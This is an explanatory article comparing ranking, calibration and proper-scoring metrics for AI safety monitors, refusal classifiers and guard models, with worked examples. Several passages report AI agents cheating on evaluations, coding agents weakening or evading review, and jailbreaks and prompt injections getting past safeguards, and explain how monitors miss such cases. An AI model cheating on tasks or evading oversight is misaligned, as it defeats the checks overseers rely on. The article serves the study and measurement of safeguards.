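# Do Ranking and Calibration Metrics Disagree About Which AI Model Is Safer?

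## What do ranking, calibration and scoring metrics measure, and what does "safer" mean?

Ranking metrics and calibration metrics both grade systems that give each case a number. In AI safety, the number is usually the estimated chance of something dangerous, such as a request seeking help with a weapon or an AI agent having just cheated on its task. A ranking metric depends only on the order of the numbers, so a system scores well if it places dangerous cases above harmless ones, however high or low the numbers are. A calibration metric compares the numbers with what happened, so about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 should have turned out dangerous. Proper scoring rules depend on both ranking and calibration, but they belong with the calibration metrics because they also treat the score as a probability.

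Ranking and calibration metrics can disagree. When a developer compares two monitors, one may rank cases better while the other gives more accurate probabilities. The choice of metric then determines which monitor the developer deploys.

### The systems that produce the scores

A refusal classifier checks a user's request or a model's answer and triggers a refusal when the content looks harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), smaller AI systems check requests to Claude Fable 5 and send any they flag to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and accepted the false alarms. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier on a rewritten set of rules, and this rerouting fell by about 85% in its tests.

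A guard model is a language model that does similar work by labelling text. Llama Guard, for example, writes either "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word). Because this label comes without a number, *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local language settings, uses the probability the model assigned to its first token as the score. That probability is a by-product of how the network picks words, and nothing in this procedure makes it a good estimate of the chance of harm.

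A monitor scores an AI model's outputs, reasoning or internal activations for signs of misbehaviour. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor on its own cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents must hack a simulated environment, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. The monitor is a language model that reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and labels both individual actions and the whole run as cheating or not. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used manually identified examples of cheating to estimate how much it missed.

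These systems are all safeguards. The operator uses their scores to decide what to block, flag or send to a reviewer. A capability predictor instead forecasts whether, or how well, an AI system will do a task. The predictor can be a person, a formula or a model, including the system whose abilities are being predicted. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state its probability of success for each. An audit removed 13 of them, mostly because they were already solved or badly posed, and the model resolved nine of the remaining 87. The same kind of forecast matters for safety when the task is harmful, such as breaking into a network.

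### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A system acts on a score by comparing it with a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A probe that takes little compute scores each exchange, and exchanges that score above the threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a classifier that takes more. The whole system refuses 0.05% of real queries. The threshold is chosen separately from the score, so the operator could lower it to send twice as much traffic to the second stage without changing the probe.

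At any threshold, a safeguard can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Guard models balance these two errors very differently. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, ShieldGemma 9B had a false-alarm rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 50.2%, averaged over the test sets, while WildGuard 7B had 13.1% and 10.9%. These figures don't show that WildGuard is the better detector, because ShieldGemma with a lower threshold would miss fewer harmful cases and raise more false alarms, and its rates might then match or beat WildGuard's.

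To judge the score separately from the threshold, one can try every threshold. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful cases scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless cases 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two harmful cases and one harmless one, so the true-positive rate is 2/3 and the false-positive rate is 1/3. At 0.35 it catches all the harmful cases, still with one false alarm. At 0.8 it raises no false alarms but catches only one harmful case. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. It bends towards the upper left corner if the score is good, and follows the diagonal if the score contains no information about which cases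 are harmful.

The 85% fall in reroutings that Anthropic announced could have come from moving along the old curve, with a higher threshold and more misses, or from a new classifier with a better curve. Anthropic verified that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which suggests a better curve, but only comparing miss rates from before and after the change would confirm it.

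By definition, neither error rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of harmful cases in the population. In real use, the base rate is often tiny. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs. Many of these came from the company's own deliberate tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 transcripts, found a higher rate in a public dataset, where coding agents severely weakened or evaded review in 1.9% of sessions.

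The most obvious metric, accuracy (the share of correct verdicts), is misleading when the base rate is low. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested forecasters that read a set of training data and state the probability that training a language model on it will make some failure, such as deception, significantly more common. The failure became significantly more common in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would have been right about 78% of the time without reading anything.

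### Ranking metrics

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes the curve as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It can be computed by counting pairs. The six-case example has nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. The harmful case with 0.9 scores above all three harmless ones, while those with 0.6 and 0.4 each score above two but below the harmless case with 0.7. The harmful case therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.778. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

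The concordance index applies the same count to outcomes with more than two grades, such as the severity of an incident. It is the share of pairs of cases with different outcomes in which the case with the worse outcome has the higher score. When there are only two possible outcomes, it is identical to the AUC, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) note in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.

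Rank correlations measure how closely two orderings agree, for example when a cheap test and an expensive one each rank the same AI models. Kendall's coefficient is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the expensive test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the cheap one swaps the middle two, five of the six pairs agree, and Kendall's coefficient is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Spearman's is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) used Spearman's coefficient to check a test of forecasting skill in simulated worlds. Across 31 language models, at one forecasting horizon, the ranking by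 forecasting score had a correlation of 0.634 with the ranking on an index of general capability.

These metrics depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. If every score in the six-case example is halved, the harmful cases score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2, and the harmless cases score 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1. Every pair stays in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC of 7/9 do not change. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same holds for any strictly increasing change of the scores, and concludes that AUC concerns only discrimination, which is how well scores separate harmful from harmless cases. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags nothing after the halving.

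AUC also doesn't depend on the proportions of positive and negative cases. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models fail, counts this as an advantage when comparing test sets with different proportions. But Petersen and colleagues mention that it can mislead when one class is very rare. False-positive rates up to 1% take up only a thin strip at the left edge of the ROC plot, but a 1% rate over a million harmless actions means 10,000 false alarms.

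### Calibration

A system's scores are calibrated if, for every value x it gives out, a fraction x of the cases with that score turn out to be harmful. The sum of calibrated scores is therefore the expected number of harmful cases. If a calibrated monitor's scores over a day's traffic sum to 40, the operator should expect about 40 harmful cases. The six original scores sum to 3.1, close to the actual count of three harmful cases, while the halved scores sum to 1.55. In the conjecture study, the model's stated probabilities summed to 53.67 expected successes, but Khaitan and colleagues counted nine.

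Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that gives all six cases a score of 0.5, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated because half of those cases are harmful, but it cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, so its AUC is 0.5. Petersen and colleagues contrast this with the opposite extreme, a model that scores every harmless case slightly below 0.5 and every harmful case slightly above it. Its AUC is 1, but each of its probabilities is off by almost 0.5. They conclude from these two cases that calibration and discrimination are independent properties, so a good result on one is no evidence of a good result on the other.

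*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when most questions have a low prior probability, a forecaster can get better calibration by repeating the base rate than by trying to tell the questions apart. Safety monitoring normally deals with rare events, so a good calibration score there is somewhat suspect until one has also seen a discrimination score.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by their score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positive outcomes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Khaitan and colleagues sorted their 87 conjectures into five bands. In the band from 0.50 to 0.59, the model's average forecast was 0.525 and it resolved 4.8% of the problems. In the band from 0.80 to 0.89, its average forecast was 0.825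 and it resolved 37.5%. The average forecast was too high in every band, and the weighted average gap was 0.513. When the errors in all bands run in the same direction, the ECE equals the difference between the average forecast (here 0.617) and the overall success rate (0.103), apart from rounding.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Khaitan and colleagues used five, while *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which asks AI agents whether their tasks are feasible, used ten. With two bins, split at 0.5, the original six scores have an ECE of 0.05 and the halved scores 0.242, so the original scores look better calibrated, as they should. With ten bins of width 0.1, each including its lower edge, the original scores have an ECE of 0.383 and the halved scores 0.325, so the halved scores look better calibrated. Six cases are far too few for ten bins, but more data does not eliminate the problem. Dimitriadis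 and colleagues cite a review which found that binned calibration errors vary significantly with the choice of bins, enough for an analyst to distort a result deliberately or by accident. Petersen and colleagues add that standard estimates of calibration error are biased by sample size, which matters when comparing a large group of cases with a small one.

ECE can differ between systems that have similar AUCs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) built predictors of whether 15 language models would answer particular questions correctly. A statistical model that used ratings of what each question demands had an AUC of about 0.84, similar to that of a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself. The statistical model's calibration error was 0.01, and the fine-tuned model's was 0.04. Both errors are small, and the difference matters mainly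 to someone who wants to use the probabilities directly, for example to estimate the score on a whole benchmark.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest average penalty when she states the probability she believes, and strictly proper if she expects a higher average penalty for stating any other probability.

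The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. If the true chance of harm is p and the system outputs x, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on x, and it is zero only when x equals p, so the score is proper. For a case with a true chance of 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.09 if the system outputs 0.1, 0.10 if it outputs 0, and 0.13 if it outputs 0.3.

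The log score, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood in machine-learning papers, is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A system that gave no chance to an event that then occurred gets an infinite penalty, which the economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, considered an unacceptable value judgement. Because of this difference, the two scores can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders. Among the solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compare, the Korean Space Weather Agency's has a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse log score (infinite against 0.587).

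A forecaster can lose points under either rule for numbers that are off as probabilities or for failing to tell cases apart. Petersen and colleagues therefore call the Brier and log scores unsuitable as pure measures of calibration or of discrimination. For someone who wants one overall figure the mixture is an attraction, and the two ingredients can be split apart again. The six cases show how the different metrics respond:

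| Scores given to the six cases | AUC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.778 | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.553 |
| All halved | 0.778 | 0.242 | 0.265 | 0.718 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Halving the scores does not change the AUC but raises the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.265. That is worse than the 0.250 of the constant monitor, which gives every case the same score. The halved monitor is clearly better than the constant one by AUC but worse by both proper scores, and the constant monitor has a better ECE than even the original. This is a reversal, meaning that different metrics rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

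The conjecture study shows the same pattern in real data. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 for every problem. Its AUC was 0.714, so a problem it went on to resolve had a higher forecast than one it didn't about 71% of the time. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 and five of the other 70, so starting with the highest forecasts would have been a good use of limited computing time. But anyone who took the probabilities at face value would have expected the model to resolve six times as many problems as it did.

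Even 0.25 is an easy benchmark to beat, because a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 only when b is one half. For the conjectures, with a base rate of 9/87, that score is 0.093. For the misalignment forecasts of Chen and colleagues, where about 22% of cases were positive, it is roughly 0.17. Their best forecaster scored 0.134, a moderate improvement on knowing only the base rate, and had an AUC of 0.801. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with no information about which actions are harmful can get a Brier score of 0.001.

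That shrinkage makes the average Brier score insensitive to skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who states the base rate on every question scores about 0.149. Predicting all the 5% questions perfectly would improve the score to about 0.125, while doing so on only the even-odds questions would improve it to about 0.024. If the rare events are the catastrophes, the average gives them too little weight, though the right weight depends on how harmful the errors are.

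### A better safeguard and a safer AI model

These metrics all evaluate the system that produces the scores. A monitor's AUC or Brier score can help show which of two safeguards works better on a given AI model. But people who ask which AI model is safer often want to know which of two models does less harm, and inferring that from a comparison of safeguards can give the wrong answer.

Suppose model X misbehaves 10,000 times in a million actions, and its monitor catches 60% of these cases. Model Y misbehaves 100 times in a million, and its monitor catches 30%.

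| Per million actions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share the monitor catches | 60% | 30% |
| Undetected cases | 4,000 | 70 |

Y is the safer model even though X has the better monitor, at least if the incidents are equally serious. X's monitor would have to catch 99.3% of cases to bring the undetected number down to Y's 70. Even with no monitor, Y would have only 100 undetected cases. Y's developer would still benefit from using X's monitor if it worked equally well on Y, because catching 60% of cases would reduce the undetected number from 70 to 40.

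The monitors also differ in how many of their alarms are true. If both have a false-positive rate of 1%, X's reviewers receive 6,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms they check are true. Y's reviewers receive 30 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Y's monitor will seem nearly worthless to them, partly because Y rarely misbehaves.

Some public comparisons keep different safety questions separate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the security company's own tests, lists how often attackers get past a model's safeguards separately from how often the model's agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. On requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These are rates of bad outcomes and don't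 use AUC or calibration error.

Measured rates still depend on how misbehaviour is detected. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Lower bounds are enough to support AISI's main finding, that every model tested attempted to cheat, but they are less reliable for comparing models. A model that misbehaves 300 times under a monitor that catches 20% of cases shows 60 incidents, while one that misbehaves 100 times under a monitor that catches 90% shows 90, so the better-behaved model looks worse. This can also happen with a single monitor if one model's misbehaviour is harder for it to detect. Comparisons are also less reliable when models work on different material. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes results for separate models but warns that comparisons between them are unreliable because each worked on a different, non-random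 set of sessions.

Calibration can help show which model does less harm. If a monitor is calibrated on both X and Y, adding up its scores for each model gives an estimate of how often that model misbehaves, including cases that fall below the threshold. A high AUC doesn't provide this estimate, because halving every score would leave the ranking of X's actions unchanged but halve the estimated misbehaviour.

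## How can poor calibration reverse the order of two monitors?

A monitor can separate harmful from harmless cases better than another and still get a worse Brier score because its scores are on the wrong scale. Halving the scores in the six-case example had this effect. A Brier score combines a penalty for the wrong scale, a credit for separation, and a term that is the same for every monitor tested on the same cases. The monitor with better separation gets the worse Brier score when its extra penalty is larger than its extra credit.

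### Changing the scale of the scores

Halving the scores left the AUC unchanged, as does applying any other strictly increasing function g. If r is greater than s, then g(r) is greater than g(s), and equal scores stay equal, so every pair of one harmful and one harmless case counts as it did before. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the function must be *strictly* increasing. A function that is flat in places can change the AUC by creating ties between cases that had different scores.

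Poor calibration can worsen a monitor's Brier score without changing its AUC, because the Brier score compares each score with 0 or 1 rather than with other scores. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe an idealized case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster states each probability x correctly, while another states 3/8 + x/4, so its forecasts range only from 3/8 to 5/8. Both have an AUC of 0.833, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.167 and the second 0.214. The difference is the mean squared distance between the second forecaster's numbers and the true probabilities.

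Poor calibration can even give a monitor that ranks transcripts perfectly a worse Brier score than one that doesn't rank them at all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, and a monitor gives every harmful one a score of 1 and every harmless one 0.99. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.882. A monitor that gives every transcript a score of 0 would have a Brier score of 0.1.

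*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests how changing the scale of probabilities affects a proper score, using records of AI agents at work. It applies five transformations to the agents' step-by-step probabilities: no change, squeezing into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, taking the square root, squaring, and Platt scaling (a standard recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to labelled data). The experiment kept the input to the ranking metrics fixed, so AUC was identical in all five versions by construction. A logarithmic proper score, however, varied by 5.7 nats (the unit of a natural-log penalty), which shows that a change of scale alone can move a proper score a long way.

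For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUC as a measure of *potential* predictive ability. Measuring a classifier's actual value in a given application requires a different method.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

To find out how much of a bad evaluation score comes from the monitor's scale, we need to know what the evaluation score would be if the scale were right. Dimitriadis and colleagues estimate this with isotonic regression, which fits a function of the monitor's score as closely as possible to the outcomes. The function can have any shape, except that it can never decrease, because a higher monitor score should not mean a lower chance of harm.

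The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. It sorts the cases by score, groups those with the same score, and calculates the share of harmful cases in each group. Whenever a group has a higher share than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the share. It stops when the shares never decrease as the score rises.

In the six-case example, the scores in ascending order are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The harmful case at 0.6 and the harmless one at 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into a group with a value of 1/2. The harmful case at 0.4 has a value of 1, which is more than 1/2, so it joins the group and the group's value becomes 2/3. The recalibrated scores are 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. Each run of equal scores acts as a bin, but the data determine the boundaries instead of the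 analyst, which removes the instability of binned calibration error.

Dimitriadis and colleagues then compare three mean scores on the same cases: that of the monitor as it stands, that of its recalibrated version, and that of a constant forecast of the base rate. They write the first as

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- **Miscalibration** is the monitor's mean score minus the recalibrated score, or how much the monitor loses by having the wrong scale.
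- **Discrimination** is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, or how much better than the base rate the monitor would do with the right scale.
- **Uncertainty** is the constant forecast's score, which depends only on the cases.

For the six original scores, the Brier score of 0.192 is miscalibration (0.081) minus discrimination (0.139) plus uncertainty (0.250). Halving the scores leaves discrimination and uncertainty unchanged but raises miscalibration to 0.153, which accounts for the whole increase in the Brier score to 0.265. The constant monitor has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.250.

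The formula holds exactly for any proper scoring rule, and Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Older decompositions, which go back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, were sometimes inexact or allowed a negative term. Under the Brier score, the new terms equal Murphy's if the monitor outputs a limited set of values and the share of harmful cases never falls as the value rises.

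Uncertainty is the same for all monitors tested on the same cases, so it cancels out when we compare them. A monitor with better discrimination has the worse mean score exactly when its extra miscalibration is larger than its extra discrimination.

Under the Brier score, poor calibration can reverse the order of two monitors more easily when harm is rare. Discrimination cannot exceed uncertainty, which is b(1 − b) for a base rate b, because the best possible recalibrated score is 0. With one harmful case in a thousand, perfect separation therefore lowers the Brier score by at most 0.001. Suppose a monitor gives every harmful case a score of 1 and every harmless case a score of 0.04. It separates them perfectly and is never off by more than 0.04, but its Brier score is 0.0016, which is worse than stating the base rate every time.

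### Limits of the decomposition

Recalibration is used here to diagnose miscalibration, not to correct it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that the regression may therefore use the same cases that are being evaluated, whereas a recalibrated forecast meant for use would need testing on independent data. With few cases, the fit is too optimistic. In the six-case example, it turns two wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which raises the AUC from 0.778 to 0.889 without any new information about the cases. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) applies the decomposition to language-model signals of whether a question is answerable. Because the fit can be too optimistic, it keeps the ordinary Brier score on held-out data as its main result. It also compares the terms only within a dataset, because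 the uncertainty term changes with the proportion of positive cases.

Because the function must never go down, this kind of decomposition can also count some calibration error as poor discrimination, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves. Suppose a monitor reads some language badly and gives harmful transcripts in it very low scores, so that harm is more common among transcripts scored 0.1 than among those scored 0.3. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, which discards the difference between them. In a numerical check, the same paper found that duplicating the positive cases changed both the miscalibration and discrimination terms, so a developer who tests a monitor on a set that is half harmful should not expect the same values in real traffic.

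### Two monitors and a thousand transcripts

Suppose a developer tests two monitors on the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Each monitor gives out only two different scores.

| | Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, high | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Monitor A, low | 0.5 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Monitor B, high | 0.25 | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Monitor B, low | 0.053 | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

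A is better at finding harm. Its high group contains 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, while B's contains 60 harmful and 180 harmless ones. Pairing each harmful transcript with each harmless one gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. For A, the harmful transcript scores higher in 90 × 810 = 72,900 pairs and ties in 90 × 90 + 10 × 810 = 16,200. Counting ties as half, A's AUC is 81,000/90,000 = 0.90. For B, the harmful transcript scores higher in 60 × 720 = 43,200 pairs and ties in 60 × 180 + 40 × 720 = 39,600, so the AUC is 63,000/90,000 = 0.70.

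The Brier scores reverse the order and put B ahead. A's squared errors are 0.01 for each of the 90 harmful transcripts scored 0.9, 0.81 for each of the 90 harmless ones scored 0.9, and 0.25 for each of the 820 transcripts scored 0.5. The total is 0.9 + 72.9 + 205 = 278.8, so A's Brier score is 0.279. B's errors add up to 33.8 + 11.3 for the high group and 35.9 + 2.0 for the low group, so its Brier score is 0.083. Giving every transcript the base rate of 0.1, which takes no information about individual transcripts, would produce a score of 0.090. B's score is slightly better than that, and A's is about three times as high.

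A gives 0.5 to the 820 transcripts in its low group, though only ten are harmful, and this group accounts for 205 of the 278.8 points. A's scores add up to 572 expected harmful transcripts, but there are only 100. B's scores match the observed shares almost exactly.

Isotonic regression replaces each score here with the share of harmful transcripts in its group. No groups need merging, because for both monitors that share is already larger in the high group than in the low one. A's 0.9 becomes 0.5, and its 0.5 becomes 0.012. The high group then contributes 180 × 0.25 = 45 points and the low group 9.9, so A's Brier score falls to 0.055, while B's hardly changes.

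| | AUC | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.90 | 0.224 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.279 |
| Monitor B | 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Monitor A, recalibrated | 0.90 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.055 |

A is better than B by 0.028 on discrimination but worse by 0.224 on miscalibration, eight times as much, so B has the better Brier score. Recalibrating A removes the disadvantage and keeps the advantage, so A then ranks ahead of B, as it does on AUC. The order changes in the same way on the log score, which is 0.785 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.179 for A after recalibration.

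### What the wrong scale costs

Someone who only wants a list of the most suspicious transcripts can use A as it is. The scale of A's scores matters when a person or a program acts on the score itself.

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4. If the chance of harm is p, not flagging a transcript has an expected loss of 4p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging is therefore better when p is greater than 0.2, so a user who treats the scores as probabilities will set the threshold at 0.2.

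| | Flagged | False alarms | Misses | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Monitor B | 240 | 180 | 40 | 340 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Monitor A, recalibrated | 180 | 90 | 10 | 130 |

Both of A's scores are above 0.2, so the user flags every transcript and gets 900 false alarms. The resulting cost is more than twice that of having no monitor. B's cost is only 60 lower than with no monitor. Recalibrating A lowers its cost to 130, well under half of B's, without changing how well it tells transcripts apart.

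The user could get the same 130 without recalibrating A, by setting the threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. But she couldn't find that range from A's scores alone. She would need labelled transcripts, as she would to recalibrate.

A ratio of four to one is only an example. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss for every threshold t between 0 and 1. Each threshold represents a user who considers a false alarm t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 2t and a miss as 2(1 − t), the area under this plot, which they call a Murphy curve, equals the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore the loss averaged over users with different priorities. A's Brier score is 0.279, of which 0.225 comes from thresholds below 0.5, where its user flags everything.

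The curves also show that the result does not depend on the ratio chosen. At every threshold, B's loss is no higher than A's, and A's loss after recalibration is no higher than B's. By a theorem that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, both orders must then hold under every proper scoring rule. The example is this simple because A's ROC curve lies above B's along its whole length. When two ROC curves cross, the order of calibrated monitors can also change with the threshold.

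### A guard model that passes almost everything

A monitor's scores can also be far too low. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested several safeguards on 1,050 prompts, half of which were prompt injections (text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions). Qwen3Guard, a small guard model that normally answers with a label, had an AUC of 0.968. GPT-6-Luna, used through an OpenAI service that returns a score for a yes-or-no decision, had an AUC of 0.888. Qwen3Guard ranked the prompts better, but its Brier score of 0.464 was about twice GPT-6-Luna's 0.228 and much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every prompt a score of 0.5. The two models' 95% intervals do not overlap on either metric.

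Messoudi and Mansar then considered an operator who wants no more than 15% of accepted prompts to be injections. With calibrated scores, the operator could accept only prompts that score below 0.15, because the share of injections among them would equal their average score. With Qwen3Guard, this rule accepted nearly every harmless prompt, but 47.8% of all accepted prompts were injections, which means about 480 of the 525 injections got through. With GPT-6-Luna, the share was 27.0%, which is much closer to the limit but still above it.

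When Messoudi and Mansar instead chose each threshold on separate labelled prompts, the order changed. The share of injections among accepted prompts was similar (14.7% for Qwen3Guard and 13.2% for GPT-6-Luna), but Qwen3Guard accepted 94.1% of the harmless prompts and GPT-6-Luna only 71.4%. This reversal resembles the one between A and B, except that the miscalibrated safeguard lets nearly everything through, whereas A flags everything. Letting nearly everything through is worse for safety, but the Brier score does not distinguish between the two failures. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts from a single dataset, so the exact shares would be different in ordinary traffic.

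### The solar-flare forecasts

The clearest published decomposition of such a reversal comes from solar flare forecasting. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of whether a flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day, over 577 days in 2016 and 2017. The Brier and log scores rank two of these forecasts, the Korean ASSA and the Dublin MCSTAT, in opposite orders. Such flares occurred on 30.3% of the days, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.211.

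| | ASSA | MCSTAT |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| Miscalibration (Brier) | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Discrimination (Brier) | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Log score | infinite | 0.587 |

MCSTAT is better than ASSA at telling flare days from quiet ones. Its ROC curve is higher than ASSA's, which is the lowest among the four forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues examine most closely. But ASSA has the better Brier score, because MCSTAT's extra miscalibration (0.027) is larger than its extra discrimination (0.017). After isotonic recalibration, each score would equal uncertainty minus discrimination, and MCSTAT's would be lower, at 0.159 compared with 0.176 for ASSA.

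MCSTAT does better on the log score even without recalibration, because ASSA gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened. ASSA is better calibrated than MCSTAT by the Brier score, but its miscalibration under the log score is infinite. The severity of a calibration error depends on the scoring rule, and a few badly wrong zeros have little effect on the Brier score because it averages squared errors.

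Among users who don't correct the forecasts, MCSTAT is better for those with thresholds up to about 0.30, and ASSA is better for those with thresholds above 0.50. A threshold of 0.30 suits a user who considers a missed flare 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Users who weigh misses more heavily than that are better off with MCSTAT, despite its worse Brier score. In the example of Monitors A and B, by contrast, one monitor was at least as good as the other for every user.

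The same two forecasters were also tested on stronger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of 431 days. MCSTAT again discriminated well but gave probabilities that were persistently too high, and did badly overall. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that recalibration can address this problem, but nothing can remedy ASSA's lack of discrimination. This difference is the best argument for looking at AUC or the discrimination term first when choosing a monitor to develop further. The argument holds only if the developer has labelled data and the correction keeps working in use.

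Some comparisons produce no reversal. In the first test, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast had the lowest miscalibration (0.006), the highest discrimination (0.073) and the best Brier score (0.144), so it ranked first on every metric in the comparison.

### How closely AUC follows each term

A reversal between only two forecasts may be an isolated case. In a 2023 preprint, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted AUC against the Brier score and against its discrimination term for many forecasts. They found that AUC was weakly associated with the Brier score and strongly associated with the discrimination term, but they give no correlation coefficients.

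The preprint is inconsistent about which forecasts these were. Its text describes them as solar-flare forecasts, but the caption of the plots refers to forecasts from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers predicted outcomes for 1,103 families. The outcome here was whether a child's main caregiver would take part in job training. The caption is probably right, since the plots mark benchmark forecasts and only the challenge had those. The journal version omits the plots.

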